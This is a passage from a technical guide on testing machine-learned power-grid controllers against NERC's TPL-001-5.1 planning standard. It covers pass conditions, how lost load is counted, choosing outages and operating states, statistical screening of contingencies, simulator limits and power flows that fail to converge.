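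These numbers affect what a policy should learn as well as how the tester judges it. Michigan allows eight seconds for voltage to recover, so a load-shedding policy trained to restore it within two might cut off customers there whose supply would have recovered without shedding. A policy trained to the eight-second limit could fail at a utility that allows three. The developer should have the utility's R5 criteria before training starts. A policy that moves to another utility needs a new test, even if the networks are similar.

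ITC also limits planned adjustments. They must bring the overloaded equipment below 95% of its rating, shift no more than 600 MW of generation, and remove no more than one line or transformer from service. A policy that brings a line down to 97% would satisfy NERC's table but not ITC's criteria. So would a policy that solves the overload by taking two lines out of service. (The company also refuses to install any new RAS, so a learned controller that counts as one could not go into service there however well it tested.)

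### The pass condition

With the category's allowances and the utility's limits in hand, the tester can write the rule for a single case as one condition:

**pass = stable AND within ratings AND within voltage limits AND load shed ≤ allowance**

"Stable" covers cascading, uncontrolled islanding, loss of synchronism and damping. "Within ratings" uses the normal rating in P0 and, after an outage, an emergency rating for as long as it lasts, then the next applicable rating. "Within voltage limits" covers the settled voltage, the change from before the outage and the recovery after the fault. "Load shed" is non-consequential load loss in megawatts. All four parts must pass, so a large margin in one cannot make up for a small violation in another.

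The load-shedding allowance is zero in P0 and in the EHV rows of P2.2, P2.3, P4.1 to P4.5 and P5. It is also zero in P1, P2.1 and P3, unless the utility already has an approved amount under footnote 12. In the other rows, NERC's table has a "Yes" without a number. Under a literal reading, a controller could disconnect 2,000 MW of customers in an orderly way after a P6 event and still pass, provided the rest of the grid stayed within limits. A test with no cap would be almost useless for evaluating a load-shedding policy. The tester could use ITC's 300 MW as the cap, or allow no more than the existing control sheds in the same case, which is already known from running each case three times.

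The rule needs a separate condition for firm transmission service where the table has "Redispatch only". Many simulators don't represent contracts, so the tester can't use them to check whether a policy has interrupted one. The tester can partly solve this by limiting the policy to plants that are obligated to redispatch, but still has to check footnote 9's conditions on neighbouring networks and load shedding. Under the footnote, planners should also consider the availability of those plants where there are few of them. If a policy relies on two such plants, the tester should repeat the case with each of them out of service.

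A controller that acts over minutes can't respond during a fault, but its earlier actions may still affect stability. If it rearranged a substation an hour before the fault, generators that would be stable in the usual arrangement may not be stable in the new one. The stability simulation should therefore start from the arrangements the controller produces.

The tester should write down the category, voltage level, allowance and limits for each case before running it. Otherwise, they could easily turn a failure into a pass by reclassifying the event as HV afterwards.

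A controller must also pass every case, just as planners need a corrective action plan for every planning event that the grid fails. The standard has one softer rule, for sensitivity cases, where planners vary assumptions such as load or generation. A failure in a single sensitivity case doesn't by itself require a plan. A utility could apply the same rule to a controller if it says so in advance.

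### Counting the lost load

A controller can make it harder to separate consequential from non-consequential load loss. Suppose a fault removes the only line supplying 30 MW of customers. The controller then cuts 20 MW elsewhere, and 15 MW of air conditioners switch themselves off because the voltage is low. The 30 MW is consequential, and the 20 MW counts against the allowance.

The 15 MW doesn't count as load shed, but its disconnection can't help the controller pass either. Under note i to Table 1, planners may not rely on customers' own equipment disconnecting load to meet the steady-state requirements. The tester therefore has to put the 15 MW back into the steady-state model before checking line flows and voltages. Otherwise, a slow voltage controller could pass because it let the voltage sag until enough customers' equipment disconnected.

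Topology policies raise a harder problem because they can change which customers depend on a single line. Suppose two lines feed a town with 60 MW of load, and the policy opens one of them during normal operation to relieve congestion elsewhere. Lightning then strikes the other line and the town loses power. P1 permits this loss as consequential because the failed line was the town's only supply at the time of the fault, even though the town would have kept its power if both lines had been closed.

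Planners sometimes do this deliberately. ITC Holdings notes that between the two outages of a P6 event, operators can reconfigure the grid so that the second outage directly cuts off a defined pocket of load. An engineer who chooses the pocket knows which customers will lose supply. A policy trained to avoid non-consequential load loss might learn to do the same thing widely, including in P1 and P3, because it isn't penalized when a line fails and cuts off load that the policy had left connected only to that line.

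The remedy is to calculate consequential load loss on the network as it was before the controller changed anything, and to count any further loss as shedding. In the example, the whole 60 MW would count against an allowance of zero, so the policy would fail. This rule is stricter than the wording of Table 1, but a utility can make an exception for a pocket it approves in advance.

ITC's Michigan companies avoid part of the problem differently, by capping the total of consequential loss, deliberate shedding and interrupted firm service. If an event directly disconnects 220 MW under a 300 MW cap, the controller may shed only another 80 MW. Counting lost load under a different heading therefore doesn't help the controller pass, though it would still help in P1, which has no cap on the total.

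### One stuck breaker at two voltages

This example shows how much the pass or fail result depends on the contingency's category. A single-phase fault hits line A. The breaker that should clear it sticks, so other breakers open and remove line B as well. Customers with 40 MW of demand lose supply because A or B was their only source. Line C now carries 110% of its continuous rating, which it can do for 15 minutes. Five minutes later, a learned policy sheds 80 MW of load at a substation that neither A nor B fed directly. Loading on line C drops to 93%, every voltage settles at 0.96 pu, and the grid is stable.

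If A and B are 138 kV lines, this is an HV event in P4. NERC's table allows non-consequential load loss, so the controller passes. If they are 345 kV lines, NERC allows none and the controller fails, even though the loadings, voltages and load shed are the same. This section's table shows two more variants and adds ITC's criteria, assuming the grid is also stable after the fault type each company uses.

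| Event, with 80 MW shed | NERC's table | ITC's Michigan companies | ITC Midwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 kV line fault, ordinary breaker sticks | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 345 kV line fault, ordinary breaker sticks | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The same 345 kV fault, but it also removes a 345/138 kV transformer | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 345 kV bus fault, bus-tie breaker sticks | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The controller passes in Michigan because the consequential loss is only 40 MW, which brings the total to 120 MW. If it were 250 MW, the total would be 330 MW, and the controller would fail in Michigan while still passing under NERC's table. If the controller had instead relieved line C within the 15 minutes by redispatching plants obliged to respond, it could have passed every version of the case.

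The policy may be unable to tell the categories apart. Suppose the two 345 kV lines also share towers for several miles. Load shedding is acceptable if a collapsed tower takes out both lines (P7), but not if a fault and a stuck breaker do (P4). Once the grid has settled, the line flows and voltages may be identical in the two cases. If they are, a deterministic policy with no memory that takes in only those measurements must respond the same way to both.

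A policy can receive extra inputs, such as an alarm that a breaker has stuck, but it is simpler to require behaviour that satisfies the stricter category. This should add little difficulty on a grid that complies with the standard, because its planners have to show that it can survive the P4 event without shedding load. If it can, shedding load after the tower collapse wasn't necessary either.

### Footnote 12 and decisions made in the moment

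Only footnote 12 permits planned load shedding in P1, P2.1 and P3, apart from a temporary allowance for planners whose corrective action plan is late for reasons beyond their control. The footnote caps the amount at 75 MW for US companies and lets authorities elsewhere set their own limits.

The cap resulted from FERC's 2012 objection to this footnote. NERC had proposed letting planners rely on shedding load after a single contingency if they documented it and held an open stakeholder process. FERC found the proposal too vague about when planners could use the exception and expected inconsistent results. The version it approved in 2013 combines a fixed maximum with a more detailed public process.

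Before a planner can include such shedding in a near-term corrective action plan, it must hold meetings open to affected parties and regulators. The notice must give the specific locations where customers would lose supply. The planner also has to state:

- the load level at which shedding would be necessary, and the expected hours per year at or above it
- the contingencies that would trigger it and the equipment that would otherwise exceed its rating
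- the number of megawatts, the number and type of customers, and the effect on the community's health, safety and welfare
- how often it would happen and for how long, based on past performance
- the alternatives considered, and the plans for ending the need for shedding

Anyone at the meetings may submit written questions, and the process must include a way to resolve disputes. If the planner wants to rely on the shedding in the first year of its assessment, and either the amount is 25 MW or more or the contingency is above 300 kV, it must also make sure that the regulators responsible for retail service don't object. NERC then checks for adverse effects on reliability.

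A conventional scheme can meet these demands because an engineer decides in advance that, for example, losing one particular line on a hot day will disconnect 40 MW at one particular substation. A learned policy is appealing because it chooses the place and amount based on the conditions at the time. It might cut 40 MW at one substation today and 25 MW at each of two others tomorrow. The planner could list every substation the policy can reach on the notice, but residents would learn very little from that. A new policy also has no track record for estimating how often it will disconnect load, and retraining could change the locations, so the planner might have to repeat the process.

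Footnote 12 governs what planners rely on years ahead, while operators in a real emergency may shed whatever load they must to save the grid. That difference is a good reason not to disable a load-shedding policy after every single failure in service, but it doesn't justify passing a policy that sheds load in a P1 test case. A compliant grid gets through P1 without shedding load unless it has a footnote 12 approval, so the policy has usually cut off customers unnecessarily. The run with no controller will show whether it did.

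This seriously constrains policies designed for slow voltage recovery. The event that makes motors stall may be an ordinary three-phase fault that protection clears on time, which is P1. If the voltage recovers within the utility's limits by itself, the policy should do nothing. If it doesn't, the planner has a deficiency to fix, and shedding by the learned policy can't count as the fix without the public review. The cases where such a policy can pass by shedding load are therefore mainly the HV cases of P2, P4 and P5, along with P6 and P7, while P1 and P3 test whether it can refrain from shedding.

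A utility with an existing footnote 12 approval could still use a learned policy in the cases it covers if a fixed filter enforced the approved terms. The policy might decide whether to shed load and how much, while the filter limited shedding to the substations in the notice and the amount approved at each. The tester would then set the allowance to those amounts. For every other case in P1, P2.1 and P3, an allowance of zero is the simplest rule and the closest to the standard.

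### Why a single score is not enough

A training reward combines good and bad outcomes into one number. Suppose a developer deducts one point for each megawatt of load shed and three points for each megawatt by which a line exceeds its rating. A line is 25 MW over its limit, and clearing the overload would take 90 MW of shedding. Leaving the line overloaded loses 75 points and shedding loses 90, so training favours the overload. Under the pass condition from NERC's table, however, shedding passes and the overload fails in an HV stuck-breaker case. In P1 both fail, so the controller has to find a redispatch or a switching action.

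Changing the weights doesn't fix this, because the penalty per megawatt shed would have to be prohibitive in P1, but in an HV P4 case close to zero up to the utility's cap and prohibitive beyond it. Averaging across cases is also a problem, since slightly better margins in 990 cases can hide a collapse in one of the other ten.

A survival score, which counts how long a policy keeps the simulated grid running, has a different weakness. A policy that sheds 200 MW after every P1 event may never have a blackout and so earn full marks, while failing every one of those cases under Table 1. (The scores in published benchmarks get their own discussion later.)

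The pass condition also hides how badly a case failed. A line at 99.9% of its rating passes, while one at 100.1% fails and gets the same result as a total collapse. This makes the condition a poor training signal, because a policy that fails every case learns nothing about which failures were close. Developers can train with whatever reward works best, as long as the tester applies the pass condition to the finished policy. The tester should also record each part of the condition separately, with its margin in megawatts or per unit, so that an engineer can see, for example, that a failed case was stable and within voltage limits but 12 MW over its load-shedding allowance.

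## Choosing the operating states and outages to test

A test case pairs an outage with an operating state, which is the load, generation and network configuration at the start of the case. TPL-001-5.1 gives planners considerable freedom in choosing both. Their choices suit a study of whether the network is strong enough, but a tester who copies them will miss many of the situations in which a learned controller could fail.

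### What planners have to study

NERC requires sensitivity cases for each of the three near-term steady-state cases, two at peak load and one off-peak. In a sensitivity case, planners change a basic assumption enough to measurably change the grid's response while keeping conditions credible. They can vary the load, the transfers between regions, the dispatch or retirement of generators, the equipment that supports voltage, or the timing of new lines and known outages, but need to vary only one. Stability studies need one peak and one off-peak case, also with sensitivities, and the peak case must represent how motors behave.

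Planners must also study selected known outages, such as a line that will be out for maintenance next spring, at the load they expect during the outage. They can't exclude an outage just because it is short. With the equipment already out, they check P0 and P1 in steady state and P1 for stability. If the utility's spare-parts strategy could leave it without a major item that takes a year or more to replace, such as a large transformer, they study that situation too. Both kinds of case are useful for testing a controller, because a policy may have to run for months on a grid layout that was not in its training.

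The contingency list covers only events "expected to produce more severe System impacts", but the standard doesn't define a measure of severity, so planners choose their own. They must also coordinate with neighbouring planners so that the list includes outages in those planners' networks that could affect their own.

### Operating states between the snapshots

A planner's near-term steady-state file therefore holds at least six operating states, consisting of three base cases and a sensitivity case for each. A controller that acts every five minutes acts on 288 states a day, or about 105,000 a year.

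Six states can be enough to judge a network, because a line that can carry the heaviest flow can usually carry a lighter one. But a control policy that works in one state may fail in a similar one, because its action can change abruptly between them. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) describes a simple rule-based agent that does nothing until some line exceeds 97% of its limit, then takes the switching action that most reduces the heaviest loading. Testing this agent in a peak case at 99% and an off-peak case at 60% would not show how it behaves while the loading drifts up and down around 97%. A neural network can have many such boundaries, in places that nobody chose.

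NERC has acknowledged a related gap in transmission planning. Its *Quick Reference Guide* (2023) proposes extra planning cases for "risk hours", when an energy assessment shows the generation fleet under stress. NERC expects these cases to reveal conditions that traditional TPL-001-5.1 studies do not. Such an hour might fall on a mild, windless evening rather than at the annual peak.

A utility can fill much of the gap from its own control-room records. A reasonable set of 100 states might include 60 drawn at random across seasons and times of day, 20 from risk hours and the most heavily loaded hours, and 20 with equipment out for maintenance. Random sampling produces combinations that sensitivity cases rarely cover, such as high transfers with low reactive support, without testing every combination, which would take 2,187 states for seven assumptions at three levels each. The test should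 also keep the planners' own cases and the extreme-heat and extreme-cold cases they build for TPL-008-1.

The records are biased because today's operators produced them. A topology policy that starts at midnight may have rearranged several substations by noon, and no recorded state will look like the result. The tester should therefore also run the policy through whole recorded days of load and generation and take some starting states from those runs. A fair comparison matches each of these states with the state under existing control at the same hour of the same day, because the policy and existing control would have left the network in different arrangements.

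Recorded states should not get the softer rule for sensitivity cases. They actually happened, so they belong with the base cases.

### The worst outage depends on the controller

A severity ranking depends on the network and how it is operated. Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, share a flow of 120 MW into a city. Losing any one leaves 60 MW on each of the others, so a planner would rank these outages as mild and probably leave them off the list. But if a topology policy opens one line to relieve congestion elsewhere, the remaining two carry 60 MW each, and losing either overloads the last one with 120 MW. A tester who uses the planner's list would miss this P1 failure.

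Changing the dispatch can have a similar effect. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) compared two ways of dispatching generators on a 300-bus test network with the same loads. One shared the output proportionally. The other minimised cost and respected line limits on the intact grid, but ignored what would happen after an outage. The share of single-line outages that caused an overload was 30% with the proportional dispatch and 61% with the cost-minimising one. Neither dispatch method was learned, but a learned policy whose reward covers only cost and present loadings similarly ignores the effects of outages.

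There is also some evidence that the ranking of outages changes with the controller. *Grouping of N-1 Contingencies for Controller Synthesis* (Junnarkar, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) studied fast controllers that damp oscillations on a 39-bus model of the New England grid, and measured how strongly the grid could amplify a disturbance after each line outage. With the original controller, the worst outage was line 25, followed by lines 4, 3, 34 and 27. With one set of redesigned controllers, the worst was line 37, which had not been in the top five. Line 37 was only slightly worse than line 25 (0.152 against 0.151), but a test limited to the original top five would have missed it.

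The remedy is to rank the outages again with the controller running. For each operating state, the tester simulates each single outage, lets the controller respond, and sorts the results by how close the grid came to breaking a limit. The test should also keep the planner's list, because the controller may be switched off when one of those outages happens. A random sample of the milder outages is worth keeping too, since the controller can cause trouble after an outage that needed no response.

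The tester should not drop an outage because no action seems able to prevent failure. The agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) simulates single-line outages for its ten highest-rated actions and prefers the action with the mildest worst case. It leaves out line 93 because earlier work found that losing this line always leads to a cascade within three time steps. That makes sense inside a controller, since an outage that causes failure under every action doesn't help rank them. In an acceptance test, the same omission would hide a P1 failure. The run without a controller will show whether the grid would have failed anyway.

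### Counting the cases

Whether a full ranking is affordable depends on the number of cases. The IEEE 118-bus system, a standard research network, has 186 branches (lines and transformers) and 54 generators in its usual form. Counting only those elements gives:

| Cases | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Single outages (P1) | 186 + 54 | 240 |
| A generator, then any other element (P3) | 54 × 239 | 12,906 |
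| A branch, then another branch (P6) | 186 × 185 | 34,410 |
| All pairs | 12,906 + 34,410 | 47,316 |

The count treats A-then-B and B-then-A as different cases because the adjustments between the two outages may differ. It excludes shunt devices and any branch outage followed by a generator outage, a sequence that is in neither P3 nor P6.

Testing 100 operating states requires 24,000 single-outage runs and about 4.7 million pair runs. If each run takes 0.1 seconds, an illustrative figure, one processor finishes the single outages in 40 minutes and the pairs in about 131 hours. With 32 processors, the pairs take about four hours, or about twelve if each case needs the three runs described earlier.

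But 0.1 seconds may be too low with a controller running. Manoharan reports about 12 milliseconds for one full AC power flow, which solves the nonlinear equations for voltages and flows, on a 300-bus network. At that speed, only about eight power flows fit in 0.1 seconds. A policy that checks ten candidate actions against 186 branch outages needs 1,860 power flows per decision, or about 22 seconds. Stability simulations are also slow, and the table uses 30 seconds for each.

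| Time per run | 24,000 single-outage runs | 4.7 million pair runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 40 minutes | 131 hours |
| 22 seconds (policy that simulates outages) | 6 days | 3.3 years |
| 30 seconds (stability simulation) | 8 days | 4.5 years |

These times are for one processor. Re-ranking all the single outages is practical in all three rows, since 32 processors would reduce the eight days to about six hours. Re-ranking all the pairs is much less practical, particularly on a real grid, where ten times as many elements means about a hundred times as many pairs.

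The tester also cannot save time by pairing only the worst single outages, because two mild outages can make a severe pair. In the example with three lines sharing 120 MW, losing any one line is harmless, but losing two overloads the third. The tester therefore needs a quick way to screen all the pairs before deciding which to run in full.

### Screening with linear sensitivities

The usual shortcut relies on line outage distribution factors. Each factor gives the fraction of a lost line's flow that moves onto another line:

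**new flow on line B = old flow on B + factor × old flow on the lost line**

If three identical lines carry 60 MW each and one fails, each of the other two picks up half its flow. The factor is therefore 0.5, and the new flow on each remaining line is 60 + 0.5 × 60 = 90 MW. The factors depend on the network's layout rather than its loading, so a program can calculate them once and then use the same arithmetic to estimate the flows after every outage in every operating state with that layout.

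For a topology policy, the program has to recalculate the factors each time the policy switches something, because the factors in the planner's file may no longer match the network. The estimate also ignores voltage, reactive power and the controller's response.

For pairs, the tester can avoid part of this problem by simulating the first outage in full, letting the policy adjust, and then using the factors to score each possible second outage. That takes 240 full runs per operating state instead of 47,316, and the tester has already done those 240 for the new ranking. If the second element is a generator, the program needs the matching factors for a change in generation. The tester can use the scores to choose which pairs to simulate in full, but can't conclude from them that the other pairs are safe.

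### Audited selective verification

Manoharan, who works at the Electric Power Research Institute, designed a method for deciding how far to trust such scores. It is meant for control rooms, where software must check a controller's proposed operating point within seconds. The operator chooses a budget, which is the highest acceptable share of violations among the skipped outages, and a confidence level. The method then has four steps:

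1. **Score.** Estimate the worst overload after each outage with the linear factors. A higher score means more danger.
2. **Audit.** Draw a random sample of outages, without regard to their scores, and run a full AC power flow on each.
3. **Set the threshold.** Start with a low threshold and consider the audited outages that score below it. From the number that violated a limit, calculate an upper confidence limit on the violation rate. If it is within the budget, try a higher threshold. Stop at the first one that fails and use the last one that passed.
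4. **Verify or trust.** Run a full power flow on every outage above the threshold. Skip the rest, apart from those the audit already checked.

For example, suppose the budget is 15%, the confidence level is 90%, and 25 audited outages fall below a threshold. If one of them violates a limit, the upper confidence limit is just under 15% and the threshold passes, but a second violation raises the upper confidence limit to about 20% and the threshold fails.

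The procedure guarantees, with at least the chosen confidence, that the violation rate among all outages below the threshold is within the budget, however bad the scores are. If dangerous outages receive low scores, some of them turn up in the random audit, the threshold stays low, and the program takes longer because it runs more full power flows. The program stops at the first failure because if it tried hundreds of thresholds and kept the highest one that passed, it would sometimes pick one that had passed by luck.

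The bound is slightly looser for the unaudited outages, because the overall rate also counts the audited ones, whose results are already known. If the audit covered a fifth of the outages below the threshold, a 15% budget becomes 18.75% for the rest.

The paper's proof uses every distinct score as a threshold, starting with the lowest. Unless many outages tie for the lowest score, the first group is too small to pass, and the procedure stops before skipping anything. An implementer can avoid this by using only the scores to choose a larger starting group.

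### Results on three networks

Manoharan tested the method with a 15% budget and 90% confidence. The operating states ranged from lightly loaded to heavily congested, and the table lists the results for each state separately.

| Network | Outages per state | Violations among all outages | Violations among unchecked outages | Full power flows needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118-bus | 173 | 63% | 1.2% | 71% |
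| 300-bus | about 268 | 4% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1,354-bus | about 1,749 | 34% | 0.3% | 47% or 23% |

The 173 outages are all lines, so the other 13 of the 118-bus system's 186 branches are presumably transformers. The paper gives two different costs for the 1,354-bus network, 47% and 23%. The 47% figure fits its headline saving of 29% to 75%, but the 23% figure would mean a saving of 77%.

The linear scores did badly on their own. On the 1,354-bus network, a conventional screen that skipped every outage with no predicted overload ran only 1% of the full power flows, and 33.5% of the outages it skipped were violations. That is close to the 34% rate among all outages, so the screen did about as well as skipping outages at random. Adding a 10% safety margin didn't help. A threshold calibrated on past operating states did worse, with 67% violations, because the same score meant a higher risk when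 the grid was under stress.

The audited method met its guarantee on the same scores. When Manoharan pooled outages into larger batches and repeated the test with different random audits, the violation rate exceeded the budget in 5.8% of batches on the 118-bus network, below the 10% the guarantee allows, and in none on the other two networks. With one operating state at a time, no run exceeded the budget.

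The test with the cost-minimising dispatch on the 300-bus network most closely resembles a new controller taking over. A threshold calibrated on the old dispatch let through 16.6% violations, just over budget. The audited method let through 4.3%, but it had to run 84% of the full power flows, so most of the saving in computation disappeared once the dispatch changed.

### Using the method in an acceptance test

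None of these experiments included a trained policy. They checked only for line overloads, not voltage or stability problems, and left out outages that split the network. A tester would have to deal with those separately.

A larger problem is that the guarantee only limits the rate of violations, whereas a controller has to pass every planning event. On the 300-bus network, the method left about 200 outages unchecked in each state. The guarantee would have allowed nearly 40 violations among them, although the actual average was about one. A stricter budget of 1% removed most of the saving, because the method then checked every outage on the two smaller networks and 76% on the largest. Single outages take little computing time, so the tester should run them all.

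It is better used on pairs. The proof requires a random audit and a fixed set of cases, each of which either violates a limit or doesn't. It doesn't depend on what counts as a violation, so the tester could replace the AC power flow with a full run of the case, controller included, and count any failure of the pass condition as a violation. A policy with random elements would need fixed random seeds. Because there are so many pairs, a strict budget also adds relatively little work. For 90% confidence with no failures in the audit, a 1% budget requires auditing 230 cases below the threshold, about 0.5% of the 47,316 pairs.

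But a 1% bound on the failure rate still allows up to 400 failures among 40,000 skipped pairs. The tester should report the pairs that the controller passed in full runs separately from those covered only by the statistical bound. Pairs that could have especially serious consequences, such as blacking out a city, should get a full run whatever their score.

### Grouping similar outages

Another way to shorten the list is to group outages that have similar effects and run a few from each group. Junnarkar and colleagues grouped outages to design controllers, but their measure of similarity also suits testing well. They treated two outages as similar if the grid, with the original controller running, responded to disturbances in similar ways.

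On the 39-bus network, they excluded 11 lines whose loss would split the grid and sorted the other 35 into as many as 20 groups. With seven groups, most contained lines that were close together, but some contained lines farther apart that an engineer might not have grouped from a map. Two different grouping methods put lines 4 and 25 each in a group of its own. A tester should always include outliers like these, because no other outage can represent them.

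The tester should check the similarity measure on each network. The quickest of the three measures that the researchers tried worked well on the 39-bus network but poorly on a 68-bus one. All three rely on a linear model of the grid and controller, and a learned policy may respond very differently to two outages that look nearly identical in that model. The tester should therefore run several outages from each group, including the most severe. If the controller passes on some and fails on others, the group is too coarse, and the tester should run every outage in it.

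## Choosing a simulator and judging runs that do not solve

After choosing the cases, the tester needs software that can run them. TPL-001-5.1 calls for two kinds of simulation, and a controller may have trained in only one. Some runs will not solve, so the tester needs a rule for judging them before seeing the results.

### Steady-state and stability simulation

Planners use a power flow program for steady-state studies. The user enters the output of each generator and the demand at each bus, and the program finds the voltages at which the power entering every bus equals the power leaving it. It then calculates the line loadings from the voltages. Because the equations are nonlinear, the program starts from a guess, calculates the mismatch at each bus, corrects the voltages and repeats until the mismatch is close to zero. The usual method is Newton-Raphson.

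A case often has to be solved more than once. Under Part 3.3 of the standard, NERC requires planners to trip any generator whose voltage falls below its known or assumed limit and any line whose flow exceeds its relays' limit. The simulator then has to solve the reduced network, and both steps repeat until nothing else trips.

A stability simulation instead follows the grid through time, typically in steps of a few milliseconds. Its core is the swing equation, which describes how a generator's rotor accelerates during a fault:

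**(2H / ω₀) × d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pe**

Here δ is the rotor's angle relative to the rest of the grid, ω₀ is its normal speed (377 radians per second at 60 Hz), and H is its inertia constant in seconds. Pm is the mechanical power driving the rotor and Pe the electrical power it delivers, both as fractions of the machine's rating.

Suppose a generator with H = 4 seconds is running at full output when a fault blocks all of that output. If protection clears the fault in 0.1 seconds, the rotor advances by about 13°. If a stuck breaker delays clearing to 0.25 seconds, the rotor advances by about 84° and may not regain synchronism. The advance would be smaller for the single-phase fault in P4, which lets some power through. A power flow does not model clearing time, so its result would be the same in both cases if the same equipment ended up disconnected.

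Some lines also reclose automatically within a second of a fault. Part 4.3 requires planners to simulate both successful reclosing and reclosing into the fault, so a fast-acting policy may face a second voltage dip moments after the first.

| Category | What power flow can check | What a stability simulation also needs |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Everything the standard requires | Nothing, as P0 has no stability test |
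| P1 | The settled grid without the lost element | Fault clearing time, and models of generators, their controls and motors |
| P2 | The settled grid, if the tester knows what each bus or breaker fault disconnects | As P1, plus the relays on both sides of a failed breaker |
| P3, P6 | The settled grid after each outage, with adjustments in between | As P1, starting from the adjusted grid |
| P4 | The settled grid, if the tester knows which breakers back up the stuck one | Backup clearing time, and whether one phase of the breaker sticks or all three |
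| P5 | The settled grid, if the tester knows what the remaining protection disconnects | Which component fails, and how long the remaining relays take |
| P7 | The settled grid without both circuits or poles | As P1, with both circuits or poles tripping |

For P2, P4 and P5, even the steady-state part needs a detailed model of each substation. Many power flow files represent a substation as a single bus. If six lines meet at a substation, three on each bus bar, a fault on one bar disconnects three of them, but a single-bus file doesn't show which three. The tester has to add the breaker layout or take the lists of lost equipment from the planner's contingency files.

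### What a simulator with five-minute steps can represent

Many topology controllers train in Grid2Op, an open-source Python package from the French grid operator RTE. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes Grid2Op episodes as sequences of grid states five minutes apart. At each step, the policy can switch lines or rearrange substations, and some policies also redispatch generators.

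Five minutes is 3,000 times as long as a fault that lasts a tenth of a second. An eight-second voltage recovery fits between two states and leaves no trace in either. On the other hand, an emergency rating that lasts 15 minutes covers three steps, so the format suits slow overloads fairly well. Its match with the categories follows from the step length and from the equipment that such a simulator represents:

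| Coverage | Cases | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state part | P0, and P1, P6 and P7 for lines and transformers | The tester can remove the elements and solve the network again |
| Steady-state part, with extra work | P1 and P3 for generators, P2, P4, P5, and any case with shunt devices or direct-current lines | The tester must add missing equipment, or work out by hand what protection disconnects |
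| None | The stability part of P1 to P7 | The steps skip the fault, its clearing and the swings that follow |

Setting a generator's output to zero to simulate an outage may leave its voltage support in place. Software changes between releases, so the tester should check that the installed version removes the unit completely.

The claim that a controller "survives every N-1 outage in Grid2Op" therefore covers at most the steady-state loadings and voltages after the outages the developer included. The substation arrangements the policy produced still need to be tested in a stability program.

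A pass on a competition network can't replace a pass on the utility's own network, because planners must base their studies on models that meet NERC's data requirements, and failing to do so is a "severe" violation. The best arrangement is to train in a fast simulator and test in the planner's program, with an adapter that converts that program's results into the policy's inputs. Before connecting the policy, the tester should run a few dozen outages in both programs with no controller and compare the line loadings. If a line is loaded to 94% in one program and 98% in the other, a policy that activates at 97% will act in only one of them.

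### Why a power flow may not solve

A power flow fails to converge when repeated corrections never bring the mismatch close to zero. This can mean that the grid has no workable state after the outage or that the program failed to find one that exists.

Suppose two identical lines supply a load from a source that holds its voltage at 1.0 pu. Ignore resistance, call the lines' combined reactance X (their opposition to alternating current), and let the load draw real power P. The voltage V at the load then satisfies:

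**V⁴ − V² + (PX)² = 0**

This has a solution only if PX is 0.5 or less, so the lines can deliver at most 1/(2X). Say this limit is 200 MW with both lines in service. Losing one doubles X and halves the limit to 100 MW.

With a load of 120 MW, the voltage is 0.95 pu before the outage, but afterwards the equation has no solution. The remaining line cannot supply the load, the voltage would collapse, and no solver could find an answer. With a load of 90 MW, a solution does exist after the outage, at 0.85 pu. If the program misses it, the cause is the starting guess or the method. (The case would still fail ITC Holdings' voltage limits, but the tester would know why.)

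The equation has a second solution at 90 MW, with a voltage of 0.53 pu, but a grid could not normally operate there. The program can converge to it from a poor starting guess, so solved cases with very low voltages need checking too.

A solver can fail for more reasons on a large network. A tap changer and a capacitor bank may keep reversing each other's corrections, one wrong line parameter can keep the solver from converging, or an outage may cut off a few buses with no generator to supply them. The usual assumption that demand stays constant as voltage falls also makes voltage collapse look more likely, because many real loads draw less power at low voltage.

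If a training environment ends the episode whenever the power flow fails to solve, the policy gets the same penalty for a numerical problem as for a blackout. It may then learn to avoid good grid arrangements only because the solver fails on them.

### A study in which 19 of 20 line outages did not solve

Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, tested a decision transformer, a neural network that predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions and a target for future reward. It adjusts the output of 48 generators every 0.1 seconds to keep supply and demand in balance. The simulated grid is a 140-bus model of the system in and around New York, New England and Ontario. The transformer learned from 12 hours of simulated operation under a conventional controller. Two automatic checks screen each action, one mainly for line flows and the other for frequency, and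 the conventional controller takes over if either check rejects the action.

For the outage test, Shamseldein removed the 20 most heavily loaded lines and the 20 largest generators, one at a time. The simulator solved all 20 generator outages but only one of the 20 line outages.

Shamseldein says that the 19 failed cases followed "voltage-collapse trajectories", but also that the failures are a known artefact of this network and reflect a limitation of the solver. The network's tight connections and narrow voltage margins are said to make it hard for Newton-Raphson to solve after a line trips. These claims need separating, because a better solver would only confirm that a case fails if the voltage really collapses, whereas if the solver is at fault, its failure to converge is no evidence of collapse. The only source cited for the artefact is a general textbook on power system dynamics.

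The generator results fit either claim. They show that the solver works on this network while every line is in service, but losing the most heavily loaded lines is also a likely way to cause a real collapse. A third possibility is that removing a heavily loaded line may disconnect a power station or split the network, as some outages did on Junnarkar and colleagues' 39-bus network. Shamseldein reports no check for this.

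Shamseldein suggests two remedies but ran neither. The first, continuation power flow (explained below), could distinguish a collapse from a solver failure. The second, falling back on a linear "DC" approximation, would not make that distinction, because it ignores voltage and so would return line flows even for a grid that could not supply its load.

When 19 of 20 P1 line outages fail to solve, either the model has a numerical or data problem, or the grid it represents would fail P1 even without a controller. Either way, the model needs repair before anyone uses it to test these outages.

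The study can claim only limited coverage. Its sweep produced results for 1 of the network's 233 lines (0.4%) and 20 of its 48 generators (42%). A separate experiment also tripped one tie-line between New England and New York. Even "passes P1 for 20 generator outages" would go too far, because for those outages the study reports frequency and how often the checks intervened, but not line loadings or voltages.

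The frequency results are also weak evidence. The simulator forces generation to match demand at every step, which Shamseldein acknowledges keeps frequency near 60 Hz under every controller. On a real grid, losing a large generator lowers the frequency, and this controller is meant to restore it. The conventional controller also held 60 Hz in the same cases, and the study has no run without a controller. The simulation allowed ramps of up to 300 MW in a tenth of a second, far beyond what a power station can do, although nearly all the ramps the policy proposed were much smaller.

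In an acceptance test, the 19 line outages would count as not tested. The 20 generator outages would count as solved but not judged until someone checked loadings and voltages against the P1 limits.

### Investigating a run that does not solve

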